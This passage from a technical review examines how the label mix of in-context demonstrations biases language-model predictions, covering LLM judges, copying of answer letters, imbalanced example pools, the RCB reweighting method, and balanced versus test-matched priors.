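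The MSVD-QA results suggest the opposite asymmetry. Without demonstrations, the judge accepted 77.7% of answers. A Yes demonstration raised this by less than one point on average, while a No demonstration lowered it by nearly seven. Part of that drop may come from the video model, which could have copied the longer answers in the demonstrations and so matched the one-word references less well. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025), which studies models that write rows of data, handles a similar problem by using a different baseline, a prompt whose examples follow the model's own zero-shot distribution. This gives the baseline prompt the same format and length as the prompts it is compared with.

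Ahmad and colleagues did not test prompts in which all four verdicts were No, or longer prompts with a stronger skew. Since *Beyond Performance* found a notable bias only in its most lopsided prompts, a stronger skew might still make this judge too strict. Ahmad and colleagues also did not test a larger judge, or one that gives scores instead of Yes or No. The experiment shows that one set of demonstrations can greatly inflate a small judge's acceptance rate, but it is weak evidence that demonstrations never lower that rate.

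### Two explanations for the missing drop

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards Yes, so a Yes-heavy prompt strengthens this leaning and a No-heavy prompt mostly fails to overcome it. Their results with balanced demonstrations do not fit this explanation well. Such a judge should still accept too many answers, but the average gap to the consensus was −1.25 points on NExT-QA and +0.25 on MSVD-QA.

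The consensus itself may be lenient. When the two people disagreed, the model that broke the tie chose the more lenient verdict. If it always did so, settling every disagreement the other way would lower human acceptance to 41.5% on NExT-QA and 49.5% on MSVD-QA. By that stricter standard, the judge would be about 14 points too lenient with balanced demonstrations. But if the two preferences simply add up, the No-heavy set should have moved the judge towards that standard, and it did not. A leaning towards Yes cannot explain this alone, so the No demonstrations must also have had less effect than the Yes demonstrations.

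A simpler possibility, which doesn't assume any leaning towards Yes, is that many answers were just below the acceptance threshold and few were just above it. Equal shifts towards Yes and No would then change very different numbers of verdicts. On NExT-QA, about 31% of answers would have to be close enough below the threshold for the Yes-heavy set to change their verdicts, with almost none equally close above it. Scores that followed a bell curve would not have this pattern, but a judge's scores could if, for example, answers that repeat the reference scored far above the threshold and loosely related ones scored just below it.

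Deciding between the explanations would require the judge's log-odds of Yes against No for every answer under every prompt, which Ahmad and colleagues did not record. If many answers are just below the threshold, the log-odds under balanced prompts will cluster slightly below zero, and the two skews will shift them by similar amounts in opposite directions. If the judge is harder to bias toward No, the Yes-heavy prompt will shift the log-odds and the No-heavy prompt will hardly move them. If the content of one set of examples caused the jump, the shift will vary widely between Yes-heavy sets.

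These measurements need only one forward pass per answer. Guo and Yuan measured the same log-odds for 200 queries in each condition of their study of label collapse. In 92.5% of the conditions where the average was above 3 or below -3, the model gave the same label to at least 80% of queries.

Neither explanation accounts for every change in the judge's verdicts. Between the first balanced set and the No-heavy set, false accepts on NExT-QA fell from 40 to 33 and false rejects from 42 to 30. At least 7 verdicts therefore changed from Yes to No, and at least 12 from No to Yes. A uniform shift of the log-odds changes verdicts in only one direction, so the demonstrations must also have changed how the judge ranked the answers.

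### Multiple-choice examples that share a letter

A question made of random words gives no evidence for any answer, so a model's choice can depend only on its built-in preferences and the prompt. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 such four-option questions and used them to test 13 open models of up to about 30 billion parameters, with five examples in the prompt. In each run, the correct answer was in the same position, such as B, in all five examples and all test questions. A model that ignored the examples would average 25% accuracy across the four positions, even if it always chose the same letter.

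Average accuracy ranged from 40% for Ministral-3 8B to 95% for gpt-oss-20b, so every model copied the shared position to some extent. The extent often depended on which position the examples shared. Across positions, accuracy ranged from 32% to 82% for Qwen3-30B and from 34% to 85% for Gemma-3 12B, but only from 92% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b. Such variation would be expected if the examples reinforce a built-in preference for one position and oppose it for another. The published results do not include the position for each figure, so it is unclear whether the largest effects occurred at the preferred positions.

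The comparison with varied answer positions is also unclear, because the text reports accuracy of about 25% for every model in that condition, but the detailed results list values between 34% and 99%. The 25% average for a model that ignores the examples does not depend on this comparison.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the mechanism may differ from a shift in the log-odds of one token. The reasoning from gpt-oss-20b referred directly to the answers in the examples. The letters also mattered, since average accuracy fell to between 27% and 54% when Nowak and colleagues replaced them with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer.

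Models copied less when they could work out the answer. In CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, giving the examples and test questions the same correct letter raised Nemotron-3-Nano's accuracy from 64% to an average of 89%. Qwen3-14B, which already scored 84%, rose only to 87%. In the additive model, the examples change fewer answers when the question provides strong evidence.

In that experiment, copying the letter always produced the right answer. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) gave base models 200 computer science questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and rearranged the options only in the five examples, so that all five had the same correct letter. Accuracy changed most in the smaller models but also changed in the larger ones. Accuracy does not show how often a model chose the shared letter, and with 200 questions,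 changes of a few points could be chance.

In both experiments, all five examples had the same letter. The experiments are therefore closer to the prompts missing one class than to the judge's three-to-one mix, and they do not show how models respond to a milder skew.

### When examples fail to remove a preference, or reverse it

More examples do not necessarily remove a built-in preference. Kossen and colleagues swapped the meanings of labels, for instance marking favourable reviews "negative", and gave LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models as many examples as the prompt could hold. The models learned the swapped meanings to some extent, but they remained less certain than with normal labels and their progress levelled off. The experiment changed what the labels meant rather than how often they occurred, so it supports the claim that built-in label preferences persist only by analogy.

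Guo and Yuan measured models' preferences for label words directly. They tested their five models on 20 pairs of label words, first without examples and then with equal or nearly equal numbers of examples per label. In 45 combinations of model and word pair, the model gave mostly one label when it had examples. That label matched the model's preference without examples in 33 of the 45 cases, and in 24 of the 29 cases where the initial preference was stronger than 1 in log-odds.

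In some of the other cases, the examples reversed the preference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct favoured "wet" over "dry" by 2.07 in log-odds without examples but mostly answered "dry" with them. The examples must therefore have an effect that does not depend on a majority label.

An extra example of a label can even make the model less likely to predict that label, the opposite of majority label bias. When the labels "true" and "false" alternated, prompts with an odd number of examples contained one more "true" and also ended on it. Majority label bias and recency bias would both have made Llama-3's log-odds for "true" higher on these prompts, but they were near zero, compared with between 3 and 4 for prompts with an even number of examples. The additive model is useful for working out the consequences of a given demonstration effect, but label counts do not reliably predict that effect.

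Built-in preferences are also hard to predict from word frequency. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* attributes them to label words that were common in the pretraining text. Guo and Yuan tested this on 14 cases in which one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, and the preference was for the more common word in only seven.

*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* found preferences in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that persisted, grew or reversed when the prompt included examples. The models classified 153 students in three ways, and questionnaire results served as the reference. Each cell below gives the share of students, calculated from the published counts, that the model assigned to the first type without examples and then with 60.

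| Classification | True share of first type | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing or intuitive | 75% | 81% → 99% | 92% → 93% |
| Sequential or global | 64% | 86% → 88% | 92% → 82% |
| Active or reflective | 52% | 20% → 64% | 97% → 90% |

GPT-4o's preference for "sensing" grew until it did not identify a single intuitive learner. A skewed prompt seems to have reinforced a built-in preference, but the study does not report how many examples of each type the prompts contained. The researchers chose the 60 examples at random and then checked that the types were represented "as evenly as possible, given the underlying class distribution". If the examples followed the proportions of the data, about 45 of the 60 were sensing learners. An even split was just possible, because about 31 intuitive learners were available for each prompt. If the split was even, majority label bias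 could not explain the change.

The label mix is less uncertain for active and reflective learners. They were almost equally common in the data, so the examples were probably close to balanced. Yet GPT-4o went from strongly favouring "reflective" to favouring "active". A majority label is unlikely to have caused this reversal. The content or order of the examples may have caused it, but the study did not vary them separately.

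For sequential and global learners, adding examples hardly changed GPT-4o's overall preference, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%. With examples, it gave the label "global" to 15% of sequential learners but to only 7% of global learners. It had become worse at telling the two types apart, which a change in the prior alone would not cause.

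## When the annotated pool is imbalanced

Developers rarely set the label mix of a prompt themselves. The mix depends on the annotated pool and the selection method, and a class that is rare in the pool is often missing from the prompt.

### Random choice

If a developer draws k examples at random from a large pool, the chance that a given class is missing from the prompt is

P(missing) = (1 − class share)^k

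| Share of the pool | Missing from 8 examples | Missing from 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |

If a class makes up 1% of the pool, a prompt needs 69 random examples to have an even chance of including it, and 299 to have a 95% chance. A single example of that class in an eight-example prompt makes up 12.5% of the labels. Random selection reproduces the pool's class shares on average across prompts, but no single eight-example prompt can match them, so a developer who draws one prompt and reuses it applies the same mismatch to every query.

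### What retrieval by similarity changes

A system that retrieves examples similar to a query typically uses an encoder to turn every text into a vector, then selects the k labelled texts whose vectors are closest to the query's. A query from a rare class tends to lie near other texts of that class, so its prompt should contain more of them than a random draw would.

How many more follows from Bayes' rule. In a large pool, the labels near a query x occur in roughly these proportions:

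odds of rare to common among neighbours ≈ pool odds × p(x | rare) / p(x | common)

Suppose the common class is 99 times as large as the rare one. If texts like the query are 100 times as frequent in the rare class, about four of the eight neighbours will come from the rare class. If they are only 10 times as frequent, the expected number is 0.7. With a balanced pool, the expected numbers would be 7.9 and 7.3, respectively. Retrieval therefore largely compensates for the skew when a query clearly belongs to the rare class, but much less when the query is ambiguous.

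The approximation also assumes that the pool contains examples of the rare class close to the query. If the rare class has only five examples, all of them may be further from the query than dozens of examples from the common class.

When examples are retrieved for their similarity to the query, an imbalanced prompt isn't necessarily a fault, because the neighbours' labels are evidence about the query's label. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that nearby labelled examples can support classification without any language model. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with a vote among the same eight neighbours that gave closer neighbours more weight. Over 19 tabular datasets, the vote was right 85.50% of the time and the best language model, Gemma3-27B, was right 85.26% of the time.

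When five to seven of the eight neighbours had the same label, departing from the vote lowered all four models' scores. When the labels were split four to four, three of the models did better than the vote, by up to 3.6 points. When all eight labels agreed, the models rarely departed from them. Following the majority was usually a good policy in these data, but the datasets were split so that the pool and the test set had the same class shares. If a pool has too few examples of a rare class, all eight neighbours may agree only because the pool contains no similar examples of the correct class.

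Wang and colleagues also tried choosing eight label-balanced examples from the 32 nearest, but this did not improve the language models' accuracy. This method evens out the labels by replacing close neighbours with more distant ones, and most attempts to correct an imbalanced pool involve the same trade-off.

### How much accuracy falls

Gao and colleagues used test sets with equal class sizes to measure the effect of an imbalanced pool. They built pools with imbalance ratios of 1, 10, 50 and 100, where the ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. Their four classification datasets were AgNews (news stories on four topics), Yahoo (questions on ten topics), and Amazon and Yelp (reviews on a five-point scale). They compared six ways of selecting examples, including random choice, retrieval by similarity, and methods that favor varied examples or score candidates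 with the language model.

The table shows accuracy for OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, averaged over the four datasets and six methods.

| Examples in prompt | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.39% | 51.69% | 47.01% | 45.10% |
| 16 | 58.21% | 53.53% | 48.79% | 46.74% |

With 16 examples retrieved by similarity, average accuracy fell from 59.93% to 48.65%, or about 11 percentage points. The paper describes the overall drop as approximately 20%, which is relative to the original accuracy.

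Doubling the number of examples raised accuracy by 1.8 points with a balanced pool and by 1.6 points at a ratio of 100, so it did not narrow the gap. Better retrieval didn't narrow it much either. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, gives separate results for each dataset. On AgNews with 16 examples, moving from a balanced pool to the most skewed one lowered accuracy by 22 points with random choice (from 70.6% to 48.3%) and by 21 points with retrieval by similarity (from 88.8% to 68.0%). Retrieval from the most skewed pool was slightly worse than random choice from a balanced one.

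Gao and colleagues also report this fall in models other than OPT-6.7B, including OPT with 13 and 30 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these models are now old, and the study does not show how large the effect is in current ones.

### Which classes lose

On AgNews, World and Sports were the large classes, and Business and Science/Technology were the small ones. Gao and colleagues found that the drop in overall accuracy came mainly from the small classes.

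The result for random choice is close to what the sampling arithmetic predicts. If two classes are each 100 times as large as the other two, each small class makes up about 0.5% of the pool, and 85% of sixteen-example prompts contain neither of them. A model that recognised every story from the large classes and none from the small ones would score 50%, and OPT-6.7B scored 48.3%. The prompt's instruction listed all four topics, so the model could have learned about the missing labels from it. Gupta and colleagues found that such instructions help with skewed prompts, but this one evidently did not help enough.

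An imbalanced pool could lower accuracy in two ways. Examples of the large classes may crowd out those of the small classes, or the small classes may have too few examples. Gao and colleagues separated these effects by holding the small classes at the same number of examples while the large ones grew. On Yahoo, for instance, the small classes stayed at 50 examples while the large ones went from 50 to 5,000. Accuracy still fell significantly. The small classes had lost no examples, so crowding out is enough to cause a drop. In the main experiments, both problems could occur together.

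The generation tasks suggest that majority label bias is not the only mechanism. The models answered factual questions from Natural Questions, in five categories such as people, time and geography, and described code from CodeSearchNet in six programming languages. The imbalance was between categories or languages, which the models did not have to name, so they could not over-predict the most common one. Performance still fell, probably because a prompt about a Ruby function contained fewer Ruby examples, and examples in another language were less useful.

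### Class weights and conditional bias

Gao and colleagues explain the loss by splitting the mismatch between pool and test data into a part that concerns class shares and a part that concerns the texts within each class. Let M(x, y) be the model's error on a query x with the true label y. The expected error on the test data can be written as an average over the pool, provided that each pool example has the right weight:

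expected test error = E_pool[M(x, y) × (w + β)]

w = P_test(y) / P_pool(y)

β = w × [P_test(x | y) / P_pool(x | y) − 1]

The class weight w corrects for the difference in how often a class occurs in the pool and in the test data. If a class makes up 1% of the pool and 50% of the test data, its weight is 50. The conditional bias β is added to w to correct for differences in the texts within a class. If a certain kind of text is twice as common among this class's test examples as among its pool examples, β is 50 and the total weight is 100. If it is half as common, β is −25 and the total weight is 25. Under pure label shift, where only the class frequencies differ, β is zero.

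The formula comes from an image recognition paper, *Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from a Domain Adaptation Perspective* (Jamal, Brown and colleagues, 2020), which argued that methods for training on imbalanced data wrongly treat β as zero. A large collection of photographs contains dogs of many kinds in many settings, but may contain only a few pictures of the king eider, a sea duck, and those few will not show all the ways a king eider can look.

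The same problem occurs in text. Suppose a class covers ten equally common subjects. A pool with 1,000 examples of the class will include practically every subject, but a pool with ten will miss 3.5 on average. A query on a missing subject will have no close match in its own class.

The problem here is having so few examples, so "bias" is a slightly misleading name for it. If the ten examples are a random sample of the class, they are not skewed towards any particular subject, and another sample would miss different subjects. Weights cannot solve this problem, because they can only change how much the system uses the examples it has.

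### Do weights for a loss apply to a selection score?

During training, Jamal and colleagues multiplied each example's loss by the weight w + β, so that examples with larger weights changed the network's parameters more. This follows from the formula, since minimising the weighted loss on the training data approximately minimises the expected loss on the test data.

A selection method gives every candidate c a score s(c, x), such as its similarity to the query, and puts the k highest-scoring candidates in the prompt. Gao and colleagues multiply this score by the weight. The formula does not justify this, because its weight applies to the error M on a pool example that the model has to classify as a query, not to the scores of candidates for the prompt. The formula would justify weighting errors when a developer estimates test accuracy from pool data or compares two selection methods on such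 data.

Reweighting scores also behaves differently from reweighting a loss. Doubling an example's weight in a loss doubles its contribution to the total, but doubling a candidate's score may have no effect, if the candidate was already in the prompt or still ranks too low, or it may move the candidate from outside the prompt to the top. The derivation therefore can't show whether reweighting scores works, and experiments are needed to find out.

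### Four standard ways to rebalance

*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) explains that resampling a classifier's imbalanced training data changes which examples reach the optimiser, while reweighting changes how strongly each loss affects the update. In-context learning has no optimiser, so a rebalancing method can act only by changing which examples enter the prompt. Gao and colleagues tested four methods that do this.

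**Over-sampling** repeats the examples of small classes until all classes are equally large. If examples are chosen at random, this gives small classes an equal chance of selection. It is much less useful when examples are retrieved by similarity, because copies have the same score as the original. In an eight-example prompt, a small-class example with 100 copies can fill every slot if it is the nearest, but no copy is included if eight examples from a large class are nearer. Gao and colleagues explain the method's limited effect more simply, saying that repeated examples add no information.

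**Under-sampling** removes examples from larger classes until every class is the size of the smallest. When the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest, this discards 99% of the largest class, including many examples that would have been close matches for a query. A small pool can reduce accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tabular experiments with eight examples in every prompt, Gemma3-27B's average accuracy was 72.73% when the examples were retrieved from 16 candidates and 85.26% when they were retrieved from the full training set.

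**Stratified sampling** takes the best-scoring examples from each class, in equal numbers. It was the least successful method in the comparison of averages. At a ratio of 100 with eight examples, it lowered OPT-6.7B's accuracy from 45.10% to 42.46%. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to its effect on methods such as similarity retrieval. A sports story may have eight close matches in the pool, but AgNews has four classes, so the prompt can include only two of them. The other six examples are the nearest stories on other topics. Close matches are valuable, as similarity retrieval scored 86.7% on AgNews with a balanced pool and eight examples, compared with 68.2% for random selection. On Yahoo, which has ten classes, an eight-example prompt can't include an example of every class.

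**Reweighting** multiplies each score by a class weight. The weights come from *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019), which starts from the idea that each new example of a class is more likely to overlap with earlier ones. It replaces the number of examples n with an effective number,

E_n = (1 − α^n) / (1 − α)

in which the j-th example adds only α^(j−1). The class weight is 1/E_n. Gao and colleagues set α to (N − 1)/N, where N is the size of the pool.

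An example suggests why these weights are too strong for a selection score. In a pool with two classes of 5,000 examples and two of 50, the weight is 0.00025 for a large class and 0.020 for a small one, a ratio of 79. Because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, an example from a large class can outrank one from a small class only if the small-class example has a similarity below about 0.013. In practice, all sixteen places would go to the small classes, even for a query that obviously belongs to a large one. The prompt would be as imbalanced as before, but in the opposite direction.

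Gao and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the assumption that β is zero. Their evidence is that pool and test texts differ in topic, but this does not show that β is the cause. In the worked example, the failure occurs without any difference within classes.

On code descriptions with an imbalance ratio of 100, all four rebalancing methods lowered the average ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference description. The first version of the paper reports a score of 9.84 without rebalancing and scores from 7.96 (reweighting) to 9.24 (stratified sampling) with it.

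### Reweighting with a tuned constant

The method that Gao and colleagues propose, called RCB, keeps the class weights but adds an adjustable β to them. It has these steps:

1. Set aside a balanced validation set by drawing the same number of examples at random from every class. The default total is 100. The remaining examples stay in the pool.
2. Calculate the weight w of each class from its effective number.
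3. Try a value of β. For each validation example, rank the pool by (w + β) × s, put the top k examples in the prompt, and record whether the model's answer is wrong.
4. Use Bayesian optimisation to choose the next value. This fits a smooth curve, with a margin of uncertainty, to the error rates measured so far and picks the β with the largest expected improvement. Repeat until the search stops, then keep the best value.
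5. For each new query, let the original selection method shortlist candidates (1,600 by default), re-rank them by (w + β) × s, and use the top k.

The shortlist has to be long because a short one may contain no examples of the rarest classes, and re-ranking can't add them. Bayesian optimisation is suitable because the error rate changes in jumps as examples enter or leave the prompt, so the search can't follow a gradient the way Jamal and colleagues did.

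The published ranking formula uses a single β for all examples, which has the following effect in the pool with classes of 5,000 and 50 examples.

| β | Small-class weight relative to large-class weight | Similarity a large-class example needs to outrank a small-class example at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 times | Impossible |
| 0.02 | 2.0 times | Impossible |
| 0.2 | 1.10 times | Above 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.01 times | Above 0.81 |

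When β is zero, the original reweighting is unchanged. As β grows, the weights become nearly equal and the ranking returns to plain similarity. Intermediate values give small classes a moderate advantage, so a slightly more distant example of a rare class can replace a closer one from a common class. This is a sensible compromise between a balanced prompt and a relevant one, and β is chosen using the validation set.

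But RCB's β, a single constant, does not estimate conditional bias as the formula defines it. For any class, the ratio P_test(x | y) / P_pool(x | y) averages 1 over the pool's distribution, as long as that distribution covers every kind of text in the test data. β should therefore average zero within the class, with positive values for under-represented texts and negative values for over-represented ones. In the work of Jamal and colleagues, the conditional weights can vary this way because each training example has its own. RCB's β is better understood as a control for the strength of the class weights.

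One of the paper's tests is hard to reconcile with this reading. When Gao and colleagues replaced the effective-number weights with class frequency, n/N, accuracy was similar. As printed, that weight is larger for larger classes, and adding the same constant to every weight would not reverse their order. Either they used the inverse of the frequency, or they let β differ between classes.

### What the tuned weights recover

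At an imbalance ratio of 100, RCB raised OPT-6.7B's average accuracy from 45.10% to 50.79% with eight examples and from 46.74% to 52.16% with sixteen. These gains recovered about half of the accuracy lost to imbalance. At a ratio of 10, RCB recovered about two thirds of a smaller loss. With a balanced pool, it made almost no difference.

How much accuracy RCB recovered depended strongly on how the examples were selected. When 16 examples were chosen at random, RCB at an imbalance ratio of 100 brought average accuracy to 51.01%, slightly above the 50.68% from a balanced pool. When examples were retrieved by similarity, it raised accuracy from 48.65% to 52.83%, recovering only 4.2 of the 11.3 points lost. The AgNews results in the first version show the same difference.

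| AgNews, 16 examples | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70.6% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 48.3% |
| Random choice with RCB | 68.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| Similarity | 88.8% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| Similarity with RCB | 88.3% | 86.6% | 83.3% | 76.4% |

This pattern makes sense if the two selection methods lose accuracy for partly different reasons. Random selection does not rely on close matches, so restoring a reasonable label mix is enough. Similarity retrieval does rely on them, and many of the close matches for a rare class are no longer in the pool, so re-ranking cannot promote them. Consistent with this, recovery is better at a ratio of 10, where small classes still have ten times as many examples as at a ratio of 100.

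RCB also helped other models and tasks. With Llama 3 8B, average accuracy at a ratio of 100 rose from 65.72% to 73.20%. On Natural Questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 21.20% to 22.93%, and the code description score in the first version rose from 9.84 to 10.90. These last two gains are small compared with those in classification.

On the Emotion dataset, which has a natural imbalance ratio of about nine, RCB raised OPT-6.7B's average macro-F1 from 32.12 to 36.69. Its advantage over simpler methods is less certain. The paper's first version scored this dataset by accuracy on balanced test data. RCB reached 23.36%, over-sampling 22.74% and no rebalancing 21.22%. Guessing among the six emotions would give about 17%, so the model was barely performing the task. The 0.6-point difference between RCB and over-sampling amounts to about two of the 300 test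 texts.

Changing the examples may not be necessary. In one of the paper's comparisons at an imbalance ratio of 100, a method that corrects the model's output instead of its prompt scored 75.58%, against 75.28% for RCB. The difference is negligible, so reweighting the selection is not the only way to get RCB's benefit.

### The cost of a balanced subset

The main practical obstacle is the need for a balanced validation set, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. With two classes, the default of 100 examples requires 50 from the rare class. If that class makes up 1% of the data, a developer has to label about 5,000 randomly chosen texts to find them. The method is therefore hardest to use on highly imbalanced data, where it would help most. A validation set of 50 still gave significant improvements on AgNews and Yahoo, and the developer can reuse the examples as demonstrations,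 but even this set needs 25 examples of the rare class in a two-class task.

A small validation set also makes the choice of β imprecise. If the true error rate is 40%, the rate measured on 100 examples has a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing values of β on the same examples reduces the noise, but an improvement of one or two points would still be hard to detect.

Because the validation set contains equal numbers of each class, the search favours the value of β that works best on balanced data. Gao and colleagues tested the method mainly on balanced data.

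A developer with very few examples of the rare class may gain more from finding others than from weighting those already in the pool. But even a severely skewed pool can be worth using. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-4.1 mini and nano, on choosing articles for 15 medical reviews, where few candidates qualify. The researchers tried random, similarity-based and class-rebalanced selection of examples. They measured how well each model ranked the rare relevant articles above the rest, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This averaged nearly 0.5 for the best prompts with examples and just above 0.4 for the best prompts without them. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier trained on word counts, also reached 0.5.

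## Balanced examples or examples that match the test data

A developer who controls the labels in a prompt can use equal numbers of examples from each class, match the class frequencies expected in the test data, or choose different labels for each query. The best choice depends on which errors matter most and how the developer selects the examples.

### What Bayes' rule recommends

To maximise overall accuracy, a classifier should choose the class with the largest value of

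P(y) × p(x | y)

where P(y) is the share of class y in the test data. Balanced accuracy gives every recall the same weight, so P(y) drops out and the classifier should choose the class with the largest p(x | y). If the labels in a prompt set the model's prior, matching the test data is therefore best for overall accuracy, and equal numbers are best for average performance across classes.

The two goals can conflict sharply. Suppose 2% of 10,000 messages are threats, and a classifier's scores follow the bell curves from the earlier examples, with means two standard deviations apart. The results would be as follows.

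| Measure | Prior of 2% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Threats found, out of 200 | 34 | 168 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 16 | 1,555 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 58.5% | 84.1% |

With the matching prior, the model misses five in six threats, and its accuracy is barely better than the 98.0% from calling every message harmless. With the balanced prior, it finds most threats, but nine in ten of the messages it flags are harmless. A moderator may want a prior in between. If missing a threat is c times as bad as a false alarm, the best prior odds of a threat are c × 2/98. This gives the matching prior when the two errors are equally bad and the balanced prior when a missed threat is 49 times as bad.

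Lin, Wang and You (2025) argue in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* that gains in overall accuracy should come from raising accuracy on the weak classes. This is a judgement about goals and cannot be derived from Bayes' rule. On many benchmarks the choice doesn't arise because the classes are equally large, so balanced examples also match the test data. Gao and colleagues assume that classes are usually balanced at test time, but this is much less likely for threats, fraud or rare diseases.

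### Why eight examples cannot represent a 2% class

If 2% of the test data are threats, including one threat among eight examples over-represents the class about sixfold. Matching the 2% rate exactly takes at least 50 examples, one of them a threat. Even then, the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of threats and n the number of examples, gives a prior of about 4%. It gives 2% for one threat among 98 examples, or for none among 48.

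With a short prompt, the developer therefore has to either leave the rare class out or heavily over-represent it. Leaving it out is risky, since accuracy on the missing class collapsed in Liu's experiments when every example had the same label. The prompt would also contain no example of a threat. Matching the test data is more practical for moderate imbalances, such as a class that makes up a quarter or a third of the data.

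### Equal numbers against random draws

In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared balanced prompts, which had one, two or three examples per class, with prompts that had the same total number of examples drawn at random. They ran nearly 10,000 experiments, each with ten random seeds, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.3 70B on four datasets.

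Only one of the datasets, TweetEval's emotion dataset, is clearly imbalanced. Its rarest class, optimism, makes up 8.7% of the test tweets. In the other three, the classes are almost equally common, so balancing the prompt only removes chance variation in class counts between draws. The table gives F1 scores for optimism.

| Model | Random draws | Equal numbers, random order | Equal numbers, grouped from largest class to smallest |
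|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.637 |

Balancing the examples clearly helped the two smaller models but made little difference to the largest. The paper states that every balanced arrangement significantly outperformed random draws on this class. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.616 when the examples were grouped by class, from the smallest class to the largest, which is slightly below its score with random draws.

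Much of the gain may come from including at least one optimistic tweet in the prompt. If the pool has the same class shares as the test data, random draws leave optimistic tweets out of 69% of four-example prompts, 48% of eight-example prompts and 34% of twelve-example prompts. A stricter test would guarantee at least one example of each class in both kinds of prompt and vary only the remaining examples. The experiment is good evidence for including every class, but weaker evidence for using equal numbers of each.

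Average gains across the datasets were small. Llama 3.1 8B improved by about 2 percentage points with the best ordering, and Llama 3.3 70B improved least. The comparison with random draws averages over datasets, so it does not show whether accuracy fell on the larger emotion classes when it rose on optimism.

Szczęsny and colleagues recommend alternating the classes, from the largest to the smallest. Compared with a random order of the same examples, this raised average scores by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5 for Mixtral and 0.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Class size probably doesn't explain the gains, because about three quarters of the gain for Llama 3.1 8B came from a sarcasm dataset with a 54–46 split, where its score rose from 0.732 to 0.778. In a dataset on word meanings with exactly equal classes, the same model's score still ranged from 0.613 to 0.651 depending on the order. Which label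 came last may matter more than how common it was. On the emotion data, where class sizes do differ, each model's overall score stayed within about one point across all the orderings.

Experimenters sometimes also balance labels to make their results easier to interpret. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses an equal number of examples per label so that label frequency cannot explain any improvement from the examples. This is not a reason to prefer balanced prompts in deployment.

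### Matching the labels does not match the predictions

Bayes' rule recommends a prior, but a developer controls only the labels in the prompt. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, show how far the two can differ. They gave five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters a single example and varied its label. They then calculated the total variation distance between the predicted and true class shares:

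distance = ½ Σ |predicted share of y − true share of y|

In MNLI, the three classes (entailment, contradiction and neutral) are equally common. Llama 3.1 8B had a distance of 0.141 without examples, 0.296 with a neutral example and only 0.007 with an entailment example. The entailment example almost exactly offset the model's existing preference, even though a prompt with one example can't be balanced. It also gave the model its best F1 score on MNLI of any prompt tested. Gemma 2 9B had a smaller distance without examples (0.014) than with any single example (0.062 to 0.122).

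SciTail, a set of science questions, is 63.3% neutral, so a single neutral example matches its class frequencies better than a single "entails" example. In both models with reported distances, however, an "entails" example brought the predicted class shares closer to the true shares than a neutral one did. The distance between predicted and true shares was 0.183 with an "entails" example and 0.313 with a neutral one for Phi-4-mini, and 0.072 and 0.089 for Gemma 2. Dikaios and colleagues drew the examples for their longer SciTail prompts in the dataset's proportions but did not compare these prompts with balanced ones of the same length.

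*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* suggests that some imbalance in the examples may be desirable. Its scores were too noisy to establish this, but the MNLI result shows one way it could be true. A developer with a small labelled sample can check how often the model predicts each class instead of assuming that its predictions follow the class frequencies in the prompt.

In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to predict how people travelled, given their personal details and five example answers. When every example had option 2 as its answer, the model chose that option 82.38% of the time. With no such examples, it chose option 2 57.76% of the time, and with randomly selected examples, 80.01%. The researchers studied GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, but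 they do not name the model used in their account of this test.

The researchers conclude that examples should come from balanced classes. Their results show that the label mix affects the model's predictions, but they report no balanced condition and do not give the true share of option 2 alongside these figures. If about 80% of the real travellers chose option 2, the predictions made with random examples already matched the overall share, and balancing the examples could make that match worse. The model also chose option 2 in most cases when no example contained it, so the examples were not its only source of information about how common that answer is.

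### Choosing labels for each query

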